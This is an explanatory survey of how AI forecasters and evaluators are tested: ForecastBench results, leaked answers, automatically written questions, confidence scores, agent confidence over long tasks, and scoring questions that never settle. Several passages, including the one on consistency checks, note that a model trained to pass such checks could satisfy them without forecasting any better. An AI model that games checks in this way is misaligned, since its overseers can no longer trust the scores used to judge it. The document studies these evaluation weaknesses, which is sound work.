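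The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test of AI forecasters that adds new questions continually. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes two kinds of questions. "Market questions" come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets such as Metaculus and Polymarket. A program generates the "dataset questions" from databases of armed conflicts, economic statistics and share prices. The systems answer before anyone knows the outcomes, so the answers can't be in their training text.

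*What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, an article from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, explains how ForecastBench scores systems. The overall score gives equal weight to a system's averages on the two kinds of question. Since March 2026 the ranking has used the Brier Index, on which always answering 50% scores 50% and perfect foresight scores 100%. The change of scale did not alter the order of the systems.

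In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that superforecasters were still clearly ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101. Models' scores were improving by about 0.016 a year. A linear extrapolation predicted that models would match the superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

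The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems had matched superforecasters by July 2026. The institute tested whether each system was as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for a system from the company Cassi AI, and 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, so none of these tests found a clear difference. The institute interprets the results as parity, not as a lead for AI, and warns that they may change as more answers come in. A test with too few questions can also produce a high p-value, so a high p-value is weaker evidence of equal accuracy than it may seem.

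Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in the comparison come from a single round in 2024. Newer systems have answered newer questions, so the Forecasting Research Institute has to estimate how the two groups would compare on the same questions, and that estimate becomes less reliable every month. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection is sound, and the institute plans a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. A reader of the institute's October post also pointed out that it compared single models with the median of a group of superforecasters. This favours the humans, because a group median has less random noise than one forecast.

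The questions settled so far are also disproportionately short-term and dataset questions. Good Judgment adds that some market questions, such as those on a commodity's price on a given day, resemble dataset questions. Parity on ForecastBench is therefore little evidence of how AI systems would do on questions that take years to settle, or on new political situations with little data.

### Forecasters who can see the price

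ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price on market questions. *The Copier Line*, a forum post by Dominus (2026), compared the forecasters with that price. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August 2026. Of those with enough settled market questions to judge, 442 had scored worse than the price they were shown, and none had beaten it after a correction for the number of tests. A Cassi AI system and the superforecaster median came close.

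The correction is needed because, if 527 forecasters were all exactly as good as the price, about 26 would still appear to beat it at the usual 5% threshold. Even without the correction, 442 forecasters would have done better by copying the price. A system that copies it gets the market's resolution on these questions without any other information about the events. Half of the overall score is therefore weak evidence of how the system would do on a question that has no market, such as one about a council's tram line.

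Developers can also benefit from the same kind of luck through selective reporting. Suppose a developer submits 20 equally skilled versions of a system, and chance shifts each one's Brier score independently with a standard deviation of 0.005. On average, the version with the best score will look 0.009 better than it is. If the developer publicises only that version, readers will see an improvement that isn't real. Testing the version on new questions would remove most of the apparent gain.

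Metaculus has compared AI forecasters, or bots, with professional human forecasters every quarter. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review, gives the bots' scores relative to the professionals' as −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0 for the four quarters from July 2024 to June 2025. Negative scores mean that the bots did worse, and only the −8.9 could easily be due to chance. Developers have since replaced the models those bots ran on, but according to the review, professionals still led individual bots on Metaculus's current ranking. A bot winning one season's contest would be weaker evidence than these comparisons, because luck and exaggerated forecasts help to win contests.

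### Answers that leak into a test

Researchers can avoid waiting for outcomes by testing a system on events that have already happened. Several papers claim from such tests that language models beat superforecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* treats these claims as inconclusive, because the tests are prone to error and many of the papers report that information about the outcomes leaked. The model may have read about the outcome in training, or a search may return a page written or updated after the event.

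A small leak can change a ranking. If a system that would otherwise score 0.150 has seen the answers to a typical tenth of the questions, it scores zero on those and its overall score falls to 0.135. That improvement is as large as the gap between two leading models in the FutureSearch test described below.

Leaked answers raise measured resolution, because the system gives those questions probabilities near 0 or 100% and is right. They can also hide some overconfidence. Suppose a system says 99% for 50 leaked claims, all true, and for 50 claims that were not leaked, of which 40 are true. It is right on 90 of the 100 claims, but on new questions it would be right only 80% of the time.

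### Questions written and settled automatically

Questions about the future avoid most leaks, but writing and settling enough of them takes people a long time. Bosse and colleagues at the company FutureSearch automated both tasks. Language models with web access read news articles and company forecasts and proposed 14,073 questions. Other models removed duplicates and questions that looked too easy, ambiguous or hard to settle. That left 1,499 questions about events in the last eleven weeks of 2025, such as whether the US drug regulator would approve a particular eye treatment by the end of the year.

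Outside experts reviewed 149 of the questions and accepted 75%, called 17% trivial or uninteresting, and judged 8% flawed. A few questions may also have been easy because their answers were already clear when the forecasters' web research began on 21 October. For example, one asked whether the US government would shut down for at least five days in a row after 15 October, and a shutdown had been under way since the start of that month.

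In January 2026, three agents based on Gemini 3 Pro looked up each answer, and Claude Opus 4.5 decided the 131 cases on which they disagreed. A human expert then checked a random 100 and found two wrong answers and two questions that should have been declared void. From these four errors, the researchers estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. The hardest cases were events that might have happened without much publicity. For example, the US Treasury had added five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list, but the Gemini agents took a lack of search results as proof that it had not.

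The models' scores split as follows:

| Forecasting model | Brier score | Calibration error | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.134 | 0.013 | 0.085 |
| GPT-5 | 0.149 | 0.018 | 0.076 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.155 | 0.015 | 0.067 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.165 | 0.022 | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.179 | 0.026 | 0.054 |

The last column shows resolution, which the paper calls "refinement." A constant forecast at the base rate of 29% would have scored 0.207. The best and worst models' scores differ by 0.045, with about 0.031 of that due to resolution and 0.013 to calibration, so the better models were mainly better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. GPT-5 gathered the research that the first three models used, so the differences between them come from how each interpreted it or from what each already knew.

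Every model overestimated the chance of a yes, with average forecasts between 37% and 42% when only 29% of the answers were yes. This gap alone adds between 0.006 and 0.016 to the calibration error, a large share of the errors in the table. Anyone with a record of earlier questions could have corrected much of it. Many of the questions were about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within about three months, and these institutions almost never did.

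The researchers also tested whether more research helps. For 500 of the questions, GPT-5 answered three to five smaller questions first, and Gemini 3 Pro used the results in its final forecast. The Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. Calibration explains all of the gain:

| Gemini 3 Pro on 500 questions | Brier score | Calibration error | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without smaller questions | 0.141 | 0.026 | 0.091 |
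| With smaller questions | 0.132 | 0.008 | 0.083 |

Resolution fell slightly, although new information should raise it. Perfect recalibration would bring the forecasts without the extra work to about 0.115 and those with it to about 0.124. Both figures are optimistic because they assume corrections fitted to the same questions, and the difference in resolution may be due to chance. Still, a developer should try a simple recalibration before paying for several times as much research. The improvement isn't certain either, since it appeared in 94.4% of random resamples of the data.

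Gemini 3 Pro came out late in 2025, after some of the events had happened, so its training data might have included a few outcomes. It also helped to settle the questions, which could have favoured it if it misread a question the same way when forecasting and when settling. Wrong settlements probably explain little of its 0.015 lead over GPT-5. If 2% of the settled answers are wrong, they could account for the whole lead only if Gemini gave almost every wrong answer a probability near 100% while GPT-5 did the same for the right answer.

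Many of the questions are also related. Diplomacy over the war in Gaza is the subject of 121 and Iran's nuclear programme of 61, and one event can decide several of them. If the 1,499 questions fell into groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they would measure an average score as precisely as about 790 independent questions. Error margins that treat every question as independent would then be about 27% too narrow. The ranking of the models is probably reliable, because it agrees with what else is known about them, but newer models have since replaced all five.

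### Differences between subjects

Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, asked whether the quality of forecasts depends on the subject. They collected about 10,000 questions from prediction platforms, filtered them down to 392 and drew 150, with 25 in each of six subjects. All concerned events between January and July 2025. Four models answered without search and then again with up to ten news extracts per question. These are the Brier scores of the two that did best:

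| Subject | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with news | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Politics | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Entertainment | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Technology | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Finance | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Sports | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

The table can't show whether both models know more about geopolitics than about sport, even though they seem far better at forecasting it. If the answer to 21 of the 25 geopolitics questions was no, forecasting 16% for every question would score 0.13 and be on the right side 84% of the time. GPT-5 scored 0.14 and was also on the right side 84% of the time. A fair comparison would require each subject's base rate and the models' resolution relative to it.

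News made all four models better on sport questions and worse on entertainment questions. The paper gives examples of how news can make answers worse. One model was asked whether applications for "MATS" would open in March, and it correctly interpreted MATS as an academic programme. After it was given the news extracts, it interpreted MATS as the Mid-America Trucking Show and changed its answer. In another case, headlines about possible tariffs led a model to predict, wrongly, that tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June.

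With 25 questions, an accuracy of 68% has a 95% interval from about 50% to 86%. The agreement between the four models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all read the same extracts about the same 25 events. The search also returned some articles published after the cut-off date. The researchers removed those they found but acknowledge that such articles can get through.

Some of the scores can't be right as they stand. GPT-4.1 had an accuracy of 88% on geopolitics and a Brier score of 0.40. If a model's probability is always on the same side of 50% as its answer, a right answer scores at most 0.25 and a wrong one at most 1, so the overall score can't exceed 0.34 at that accuracy. The models had to give an answer and a "confidence" between 0 and 1, which could mean confidence in the answer or the probability of yes. The paper's examples include a "no" with a confidence of 0.34 and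 another with 0.85. If a confident "no" was scored as a confident "yes", some good forecasts received very bad scores. The examples of misleading news are still useful, but calibration needs to be tested again, preferably with current models, since developers have replaced all four.

### One model in several roles

A developer can also have several copies of a model work on each question. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, compared five ways of organising copies of Claude Opus 4.6:

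- In the pipeline, one copy does research, the next analyses the result and the last makes the forecast.
- In the independent group, three copies forecast separately and the system combines their forecasts.
- In the planner arrangement, one copy divides the question among specialists and combines what they report.
- In the debate, three copies read one another's forecasts and revise their own.
- In the consensus arrangement, three copies revise until they are within five percentage points of one another, or until three rounds have passed.

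The copies answered 100 Polymarket questions that resolved at least a month after the model's training data ended. They could not search the web, but they could look up a market's description and price history.

| Arrangement | Brier score | Calibration error | Resolution | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 0.153 | 0.013 | 0.109 | $0.36 |
| Independent group | 0.159 | 0.020 | 0.110 | $0.10 |
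| Planner | 0.162 | 0.025 | 0.112 | $0.31 |
| Debate | 0.170 | 0.020 | 0.100 | $0.23 |
| Consensus | 0.181 | 0.026 | 0.094 | $0.10 |

The 0.028 difference between the pipeline and the consensus arrangement consists of 0.013 in calibration and 0.015 in resolution. The pipeline beat the independent group and the planner only because it was better calibrated. Its resolution was marginally lower than theirs, although the paper's text calls it the highest. The debate had the same calibration error as the independent group but did worse because its resolution was lower. Lower resolution would be expected if copies that see each other's forecasts give up correct minority views, and the researchers had predicted this result before they ran the test.

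The differences between the five arrangements may all be due to chance, because the test used only 100 questions. The smallest p-value among the ten pairwise comparisons was 0.075, before any correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers estimate that it would take 390 to 480 questions to confirm that the consensus arrangement is worse than the others, and more than 1,100 to separate most of the rest. The calibration figures are especially doubtful because, with 100 questions in ten bins, chance alone can produce a calibration error of about 0.017, and the five arrangements had errors between 0.013 and 0.026.

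The pipeline cost over three times as much as the independent group for a gain of 0.006, which could easily be luck. None of the five beat the market price from a day before the outcome, which scored 0.152. The AIA Forecaster also did worse than the market on its harder questions. Newer Claude models have since replaced the one in this test.

### Confidence in a system's own answers

A company that uses a language model to answer customers may want to send out the answers that are very probably right and have a person check the rest. To do this, it needs to estimate the probability that each answer is right. Alves and Vermeersch (2026) compared eight ways of estimating this probability in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*.

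They had Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, answer 10,705 questions, and a program graded the answers against a key. About 81% were right. Nearly all the questions came from SQuAD, a set in which the answer appears in a passage that the model is given. The confidence came from these methods:

- A "confidence head" reads the numbers inside the model's last layer after it has answered, and turns them into a probability. The researchers fitted it to about 75,000 graded answers.
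- Three text-only predictors, fitted to the same graded answers, see only the passage, question and answer. They would also work with a model whose inner workings are secret.
- The word probability is an average of the probabilities that the model gave to the words of its answer.
- Laya, a separate model built to answer set questions with a probability, says whether the answer is right.
- In self-judging, Gemma grades its own answer in a separate request.
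- In self-scoring, Gemma writes a confidence next to its answer.

The last column of the table shows the share of answers that the company could send out unchecked if 95% of these had to be right:

| Method | ECE | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | Brier score after recalibration | Sent out at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence head | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.064 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 62.1% |
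| Text only, boosted trees | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.191 | 0.10 | 17.8% |
| Text only, random forest | 0.30 | 0.095 | 0.06 | 0.194 | 0.10 | 22.7% |
| Text only, linear | 0.23 | 0.074 | 0.056 | 0.175 | 0.10 | 9.0% |
| Word probability | 0.11 | 0.029 | 0.051 | 0.134 | 0.10 | 15.4% |
| Laya | 0.07 | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.2% |
| Self-judging | 0.07 | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.5% |
| Self-scoring | 0.07 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0% |
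| Base rate every time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | – | – |

Laya, self-judging and self-scoring tie for the lowest ECE of the eight, but self-scoring has less than half the resolution of the other two. Gemma used only eight different values when it scored itself, and most were close to the base rate, so a user would learn almost nothing from them.

Only the confidence head had higher resolution than the text-only predictors, but poor calibration gave those predictors worse Brier scores than the constant guess (0.175 to 0.194, against 0.16). Both the text-only predictors and the confidence head were much too doubtful, partly because of how the researchers had trained them. The training gave extra weight to wrong answers and used a stricter answer key than the test did. When the test used the strict key as well, the confidence head's calibration error fell from 0.07 to 0.03.

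Platt scaling removed nearly all of the calibration error. The head's ECE fell from 0.22 to 0.006, and its Brier score fell from 0.16 to 0.09, the best of any method. Self-scoring's Brier score stayed at 0.15 because its scores had little resolution, so correcting their calibration could not help much. A company choosing a method by ECE would have picked one of the three that could send out almost nothing at the 95% target.

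Even the Brier score would have been a poor guide to performance on this task. Before recalibration, Laya had the best score, yet only 0.2% of the answers could be released on its judgment without a person checking them. Meeting a strict target depends on the answers with the highest confidence, and Laya made too many errors among those. The Brier score averages over all the answers, including the many that a person would check anyway.

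The comparison is limited because the confidence head had learned from graded answers to the same kind of question, while the last four methods in the list had no such training. On six other question sets, where Gemma was right 65% of the time, the head still ranked answers best. But the share of answers it could send out at the 95% target fell from 62% to 21%, even with a threshold chosen afterwards to suit the new questions. No other method could send out more than 0.4%.

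Self-judging and self-scoring may also have scored low because the model tested was a small one from 2024, and a much larger model might judge its own answers better. On the 164 questions that weren't from SQuAD, self-judging had an AUC of 0.66 and the confidence head 0.62, a difference that chance could easily explain. The question sets are public, so Gemma may have seen some of the answers in training. The error margins were calculated as if the answers were independent, although many SQuAD questions share a passage. The researchers work for Egen AI, a consulting company that paid for the study. Their code isn't public, so anyone checking the results would have to rebuild the methods from the description.

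### Confidence during long tasks

An AI agent works through a task in steps, for example by searching, reading and searching again, and it can estimate its chance of success after each one. Lin and colleagues tested these estimates on 300 HotpotQA questions, with at most six steps each, and on ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent has up to 50 steps to do things like find an object and put it somewhere. They found that the estimates don't reliably predict success better than the step number does.

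| Task and model | Source of the probability | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | Agent's statement | 0.125 | 0.251 | 0.59 |
| | Step number only | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.56 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | Agent's statement | 0.209 | 0.300 | 0.53 |
| | Step number only | 0.021 | 0.168 | 0.76 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | Agent's statement | 0.650 | 0.595 | 0.29 |
| | Step number only | 0.009 | 0.089 | 0.77 |

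The agents' stated chances of success scored no better than answering 50% every time. In ALFWorld, successful runs finish early and failing ones continue to the step limit, so an agent still working at step 45 has probably failed. The agents didn't lower their estimates accordingly. Over the last ten steps, Qwen's estimates were 42 percentage points too high on average and Llama's were 83. In the first ten steps, Qwen's were 12 points too low.

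On HotpotQA, Qwen's stated confidence was 17 points too low after the first step and 32 points too high after the sixth. Isotonic recalibration on all steps together cut the expected calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. A developer who wants to stop failing runs needs accurate estimates at the late steps, and would have to correct early and late estimates separately.

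After recalibration, Llama's results are an extreme case of good calibration without information. Its original AUC of 0.29 means it usually gave higher chances of success to runs that failed than to runs that succeeded. Because the ranking was reversed, isotonic recalibration merged nearly all the statements into one value. The ECE then fell below 0.001, and the AUC was 0.50, the same as for a constant guess. Reversing the original ranking would have given an AUC of 0.71, which is useful but still lower than the AUC of the step number.

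In August 2026, the researchers tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answered 72% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 66% for Qwen. But its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.248, about twice Qwen's, and it was overconfident at every step. Its stated confidence ranked its runs better than the step number did, so it contained some information that recalibration might bring out.

These tests accounted for related data more carefully than most. The 954 statements on HotpotQA came from only 300 runs, and all the statements in a run share one outcome, so the researchers resampled whole runs to calculate the margins of error. They also refitted their corrections to each resample, which roughly doubled the margins for the fitted methods. After they adjusted for the number of comparisons, the differences between Qwen's statements and the step number were no longer significant on HotpotQA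 but were still significant in ALFWorld.

A test's design can also leak the answer. On HotpotQA, runs that ended after three steps succeeded 77% of the time, while those that reached the six-step limit succeeded 13% of the time. A predictor that knew each run's final length had an AUC of 0.65, compared with 0.56 for one that knew only the current step. The first predictor could not be used during a live run because the final length is not yet known.

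The evidence on long tasks comes from two small models in one simulated household. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, dates from 2024, and the researchers discarded 96 of its 512 runs because of a technical fault. The only leading commercial model in the study did the short task, and only 13 of its statements came late in a run. Overconfidence late in a run appeared with all four models, but the study did not measure how large it is in current systems on long tasks.

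## Judging questions that are never clearly settled

Computing calibration or resolution requires knowing which answers were right. A foundation that asks an AI evaluator how valuable a research programme was will never know the right answer. As with the benefits of the tram line, nobody can observe what would have happened without the programme, and the foundation's own staff may disagree about how much its discoveries are worth. The observed share oₖ in Murphy's formula is therefore unknown for every group of answers, so the foundation can't calculate calibration error or resolution.

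When a question has no clear outcome, a tester can instead check an evaluator's answer against a later verdict, other people's answers, the evaluator's answers to related questions, or its answers to rewordings of the same question. An evaluator can pass any of these tests and still be wrong.

### Whether to ask vague questions at all

Some people would rather stop asking such questions. In an online exchange with Gooen, one commenter argued that "goodness" is at best a label for a set of specific measures. For a film, these would be ratings, revenue and awards, and forecasters could predict those instead. The commenter added that people with a stake in the answer will interpret a vague question in whatever way suits them.

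Gooen replied that precise definitions are hard to write, especially when several groups have to agree on them, and that almost any definition of value leaves something vague. He couldn't define a film's quality, but he finds reviews good enough for his purposes, so he thinks predicting what reviewers will say is reasonable. He also suggested collecting, say, 20 ways of measuring how much value an organisation has created, and using a prediction market to forecast how well each would work.

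The commenter's advice works well when a measure captures most of what the user cares about, but less well for the research programme. A foundation that replaces "valuable" with "often cited" will get forecasts it can check, but they will be about citations rather than value. Precise questions can also be useless in practice. Another participant in the exchange imagined comparing grants by their effect on the chance of human extinction. If a grant changes that chance by one in a million, and each forecast is off by a percentage point, the error is 10,000 times as large as the effect.

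Gooen's case that AI systems make evaluation feasible depends mostly on cost and repeatability. A language model can answer the same question fifty times without remembering its earlier answers, which a panel of experts can't do. A developer can also keep a version of the model fixed, change one instruction and see how the answers change. Once trained, the system doesn't need a reward for each answer, so most questions can go unsettled. This makes an evaluator easier to study, but the developer still needs some standard to compare its answers with.

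### Predicting a later and more careful verdict

One standard for these questions is the verdict of a panel, or of an AI system with more time and evidence. The evaluator predicts the verdict on every question, the panel judges a random sample, and a proper scoring rule compares the predictions with the verdicts. If the evaluator can't tell which questions the panel will judge, its best strategy is to forecast the panel's verdict honestly on every question. The sample has to be random because a panel that reviewed only the programmes people complained about would see mostly failures.

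Sampling matters because careful verdicts are expensive. In *Benchmarking AI Research Evaluation*, The Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate research, puts the cost at about $1,700 per paper. At that price, 200 verdicts would cost $340,000 and 10,000 would cost $17 million. In *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, Unell, Dullerud and colleagues ask whether there is a limit to how many human ratings are needed to check an AI judge.

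The sample can also correct the evaluator's averages. Suppose the evaluator judges 62% of 10,000 programmes worthwhile. In the sample of 200, it judges 61% worthwhile and the panel judges 52% worthwhile. The evaluator's figure is about 9 points too high, so a better estimate for all 10,000 is 53%. Statisticians call this kind of method prediction-powered inference.

Under this approach, the evaluator may become calibrated to the panel's biases. Suppose the panel gives papers from famous universities 10 extra points out of 100. An evaluator that adds the same 10 points will score better than one that ignores the university, and it will look perfectly calibrated. With a larger sample, it would only learn the bias more exactly. To find the bias, a tester could show two panels the same paper with different universities listed. The Unjournal plans a similar test of AI ratings, varying features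 such as the prestige of the author or institution.

A participant in Gooen's exchange suggested asking how much more value one organisation produced than another. If a judge is equally generous to both, the generosity cancels out. The comparison would not remove a preference for famous universities, because that preference affects only some of the cases.

Panels also disagree with one another. If the ratings of two independent panels correlate at 0.5, even an evaluator that gave the average rating of a thousand such panels would correlate at only about √0.5, or 0.71, with any one of them. A good evaluator can therefore show only a moderate correlation because the panel is inconsistent. To measure how consistent panels are, a tester needs verdicts from two of them on at least some of the questions.

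Several AI judges could replace the panel at a fraction of the cost, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. By the standard formula, the ten judges provide as much information as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent ones. Adding more judges with the same error correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.21, or about 4.8. The dependence was even stronger among the most accurate leading models, including those from different companies. In up to 28% of comparisons between two systems, one seemed significantly better only if the researchers ignored the shared errors.

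*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues, more optimistically, that agreement among independently trained models can be used to select the right answer when their errors have little correlation. But its method needs a definite rule for when two answers are the same, such as equality in mathematics or the same choice on a multiple-choice test. Ten models that call a research programme "fairly valuable" may not mean the same thing. Hossain and colleagues advise choosing the voting method on trusted examples before using it on new cases, which again requires some questions with known answers.

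### Scoring answers against other people's answers

Economists have looked for ways to reward honest answers when nobody will ever settle the question. In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum. Respondents give their own answer and predict what share of the others will give each answer. The main part of the score for an answer is

ln(share who gave the answer / share that respondents predicted)

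where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. An answer earns points if it is more common than people expected. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

This can make honesty the best strategy because people who hold an opinion have some evidence that others hold it too. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of research programme. Of the many reviewers, 60% privately approve of the first kind and 30% of the second, and nobody knows which kind this one is. A reviewer who approves of it expects 50% of the others to approve, and one who doesn't expects 41%. If everyone else is honest, these are a reviewer's expected scores:

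| Reviewer's real opinion | Answers "worthwhile" | Answers "not worthwhile" |
|---|---|---|
| Worthwhile | 0.05 | −0.12 |
| Not worthwhile | −0.14 | 0.03 |

Honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that each reviewer does best by answering honestly when the others do. The proof requires many reviewers who start from the same assumptions, draw the same conclusions from the same opinion, and expect the others to be honest.

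*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes a test in which people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items didn't exist. The Bayesian Truth Serum score heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise these, and paying participants by their scores made them more honest. But the test concerned what people knew about their own memories, whereas reviewers judging a research programme can all be honest and still all be wrong.

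A related method also tries to find the truth. According to the blog post *Surprising Popularity*, an answer is more likely to be right if more people give it than the group predicted. The post says this works for almost any topic, even moral ones, because nobody has to check the answer later. Suppose 60% of people say Sydney is the capital of Australia and 40% say Canberra, but on average people predicted that only 25% would say Canberra. The method picks Canberra, because people who know the answer also know that many others don't. If the question is about a research programme, though, the surprisingly large minority may just be enthusiasts.

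The truth serum also works poorly for AI evaluators that can predict each other's answers. If the predicted shares equal the actual ones, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so every answer gets 0 on this part of the score. Copies of one model may predict each other almost this accurately.

Rewarding forecasters simply for agreeing with each other gives them a reason to be dishonest. Suppose two forecasters each have a hint that is right 70% of the time, and neither sees the other's. If the first believes a claim is 70% likely, it should expect the second to say 70% with probability 0.58 and 30% otherwise, for an average of about 53%. Scoring the first forecast against the second with a proper scoring rule therefore rewards the first forecaster for saying 53% instead of the 70% it believes.

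Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, avoid this by comparing each forecaster with one who knows much more:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and give their own.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability.
3. The last forecast takes the place of the outcome. Most forecasters receive the improvement in expected log score between the forecast before theirs and their own, calculated as if the last forecast were the true probability.
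4. The last few receive a flat fee, because too little new information arrives between their forecasts and the end.

If a forecaster raises the probability from 50% to 70% and the last forecast is 80%, the forecaster gains 0.8 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.3/0.5), or 0.17. If the last forecast is 50%, the forecaster loses 0.09.

Honesty is an equilibrium in this market under five assumptions:

- All forecasters are rational, care only about their average payment, and know this about one another.
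- They start from the same beliefs.
- Different pieces of evidence always lead to different probabilities.
- Once the truth is given, one forecaster's evidence says nothing about another's.
- Everyone's evidence is at least slightly informative, and nobody's is decisive.

The last forecaster must also have much more evidence than the forecaster it is compared with. If each hint is right 70% of the time, the last forecaster needs about 45 additional independent hints before the proof guarantees that the other forecaster's honest belief is within one percentage point of what it should expect the last forecast to be. If each hint is right 80% of the time, 21 are enough.

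Repeating the previous number is also an equilibrium, but it pays nothing, so Srinivasan and colleagues consider it less plausible. They say empirical tests are the most important next step. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is more sceptical of the simpler idea of settling an ordinary market at its own final price, because such a market is a bubble with no fundamental value. Researchers once settled a market on scientific replications this way when the replications took too long, and its prices had correctly predicted 75% of the results. This isn't evidence for the idea, because the traders had believed that real outcomes would decide their payments.

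The assumption of independent evidence is the hardest for AI evaluators to meet. Forty-five copies of a model that have read the same articles do not have 45 independent hints. They may all move towards the same error, and the market will reward them for doing so.

### Checking answers against one another

Even if nobody can check an answer against the world, a tester can check whether several answers fit together. Suppose an evaluator gives these probabilities for a medical test that the research programme developed:

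- A, a national health service will adopt it by 2035: 30%
- B, a company will sell it abroad by 2035: 25%
- A or B: 65%

The chance of "A or B" can't be less than 30%, the larger of the two chances, or more than 55%, their sum. If the evaluator were willing to bet at these prices, someone could pay it 0.30 for a ticket that pays 1 if A happens and 0.25 for a similar ticket on B, then sell it a ticket on "A or B" for 0.65. The bettor is then 0.10 ahead, and if neither event happens, no ticket pays out. If one happens, the bettor receives 1 and pays 1. If both happen, the bettor receives 2 and pays 1. The evaluator loses at least 0.10 in every case.

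The conflict doesn't show whether the 65% is too high or the other two numbers are too low. Splitting the correction equally gives 33.3%, 28.3% and 61.7%, which lowers the total squared error in every possible case. But the guaranteed improvement is only 0.0033, or about 0.001 per question on the Brier score. Even a large inconsistency can therefore be easy to fix without the fix improving the forecasts much.

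Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether consistency nevertheless predicts accuracy. They took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 questions based on news articles, all with known answers. From these they built groups of related questions that test ten rules of probability. They then compared the size of each forecaster's violations, measured by the profit a bettor could guarantee, with its Brier score. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate:

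| Rule | Questions from forecasting sites | News questions | Does answering 50% to everything obey it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of A × chance of B given A = chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
| The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |
| "A or B" = A + "B but not A" | 0.20 | 0.63 | No |
| "A and B" is within the limits set by A and B | 0.68 | 0.54 | Yes |
| A and "not A" add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
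| "A or B" is within the limits set by A and B | 0.14 | −0.24 | Yes |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 | No |

Rules about conditional probability were much better guides to accuracy than the rule that the medical example breaks, which was nearly useless. One possible reason is that a forecaster who knows nothing can obey many of the other rules by answering 50% every time. This strategy breaks three of the rules in the table, and those three had the highest correlations on the news questions.

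The evidence comes from a few 2024 models, and better models tend to be both more accurate and more consistent. Errors on a general knowledge test also correlated with the Brier score, at 0.55 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.38 on news questions. The combined rules correlated with it only somewhat more strongly. Even a reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-mini, gave clearly inconsistent answers to about half of the "A or B" groups.

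Paleka and colleagues also tried forcing a forecaster to be consistent. Their program asks it related questions, finds the probabilities closest to the answers that satisfy a chosen rule, and reports those. This made the forecasts more consistent with that rule, but not reliably more accurate or more consistent with other rules. The researchers warn that a model trained for consistency could learn to pass the checks without forecasting any better. They also published 3,000 consistency checks on questions about events up to 2028, which anyone can run now.

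*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* describes two further checks that don't require known outcomes. The first looks for confirmation bias by testing whether an evaluator's first estimate predicts how it later revises that estimate. If more thought usually moves it from 70% to 75% and from 30% to 25%, the average change is zero, but the direction is predictable, so the evaluator is exaggerating its first estimate. Models with more of this bias did worse at forecasting and at judging academic papers. The second check measures how well a separate model can predict an evaluator's answer from the evaluator's answers to other questions. Models with more predictable answers tended to rank higher on LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes, though what users like may differ from what is true.

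### Asking the same question in many ways

A tester can also repeat a single question. *Opinion Fuzzing*, which Gooen published in December 2025, proposes asking several models the same question in 4 to 20 wordings and from the viewpoints of different people, such as an expert or a sceptic. The tester then studies how the answers vary instead of only averaging them.

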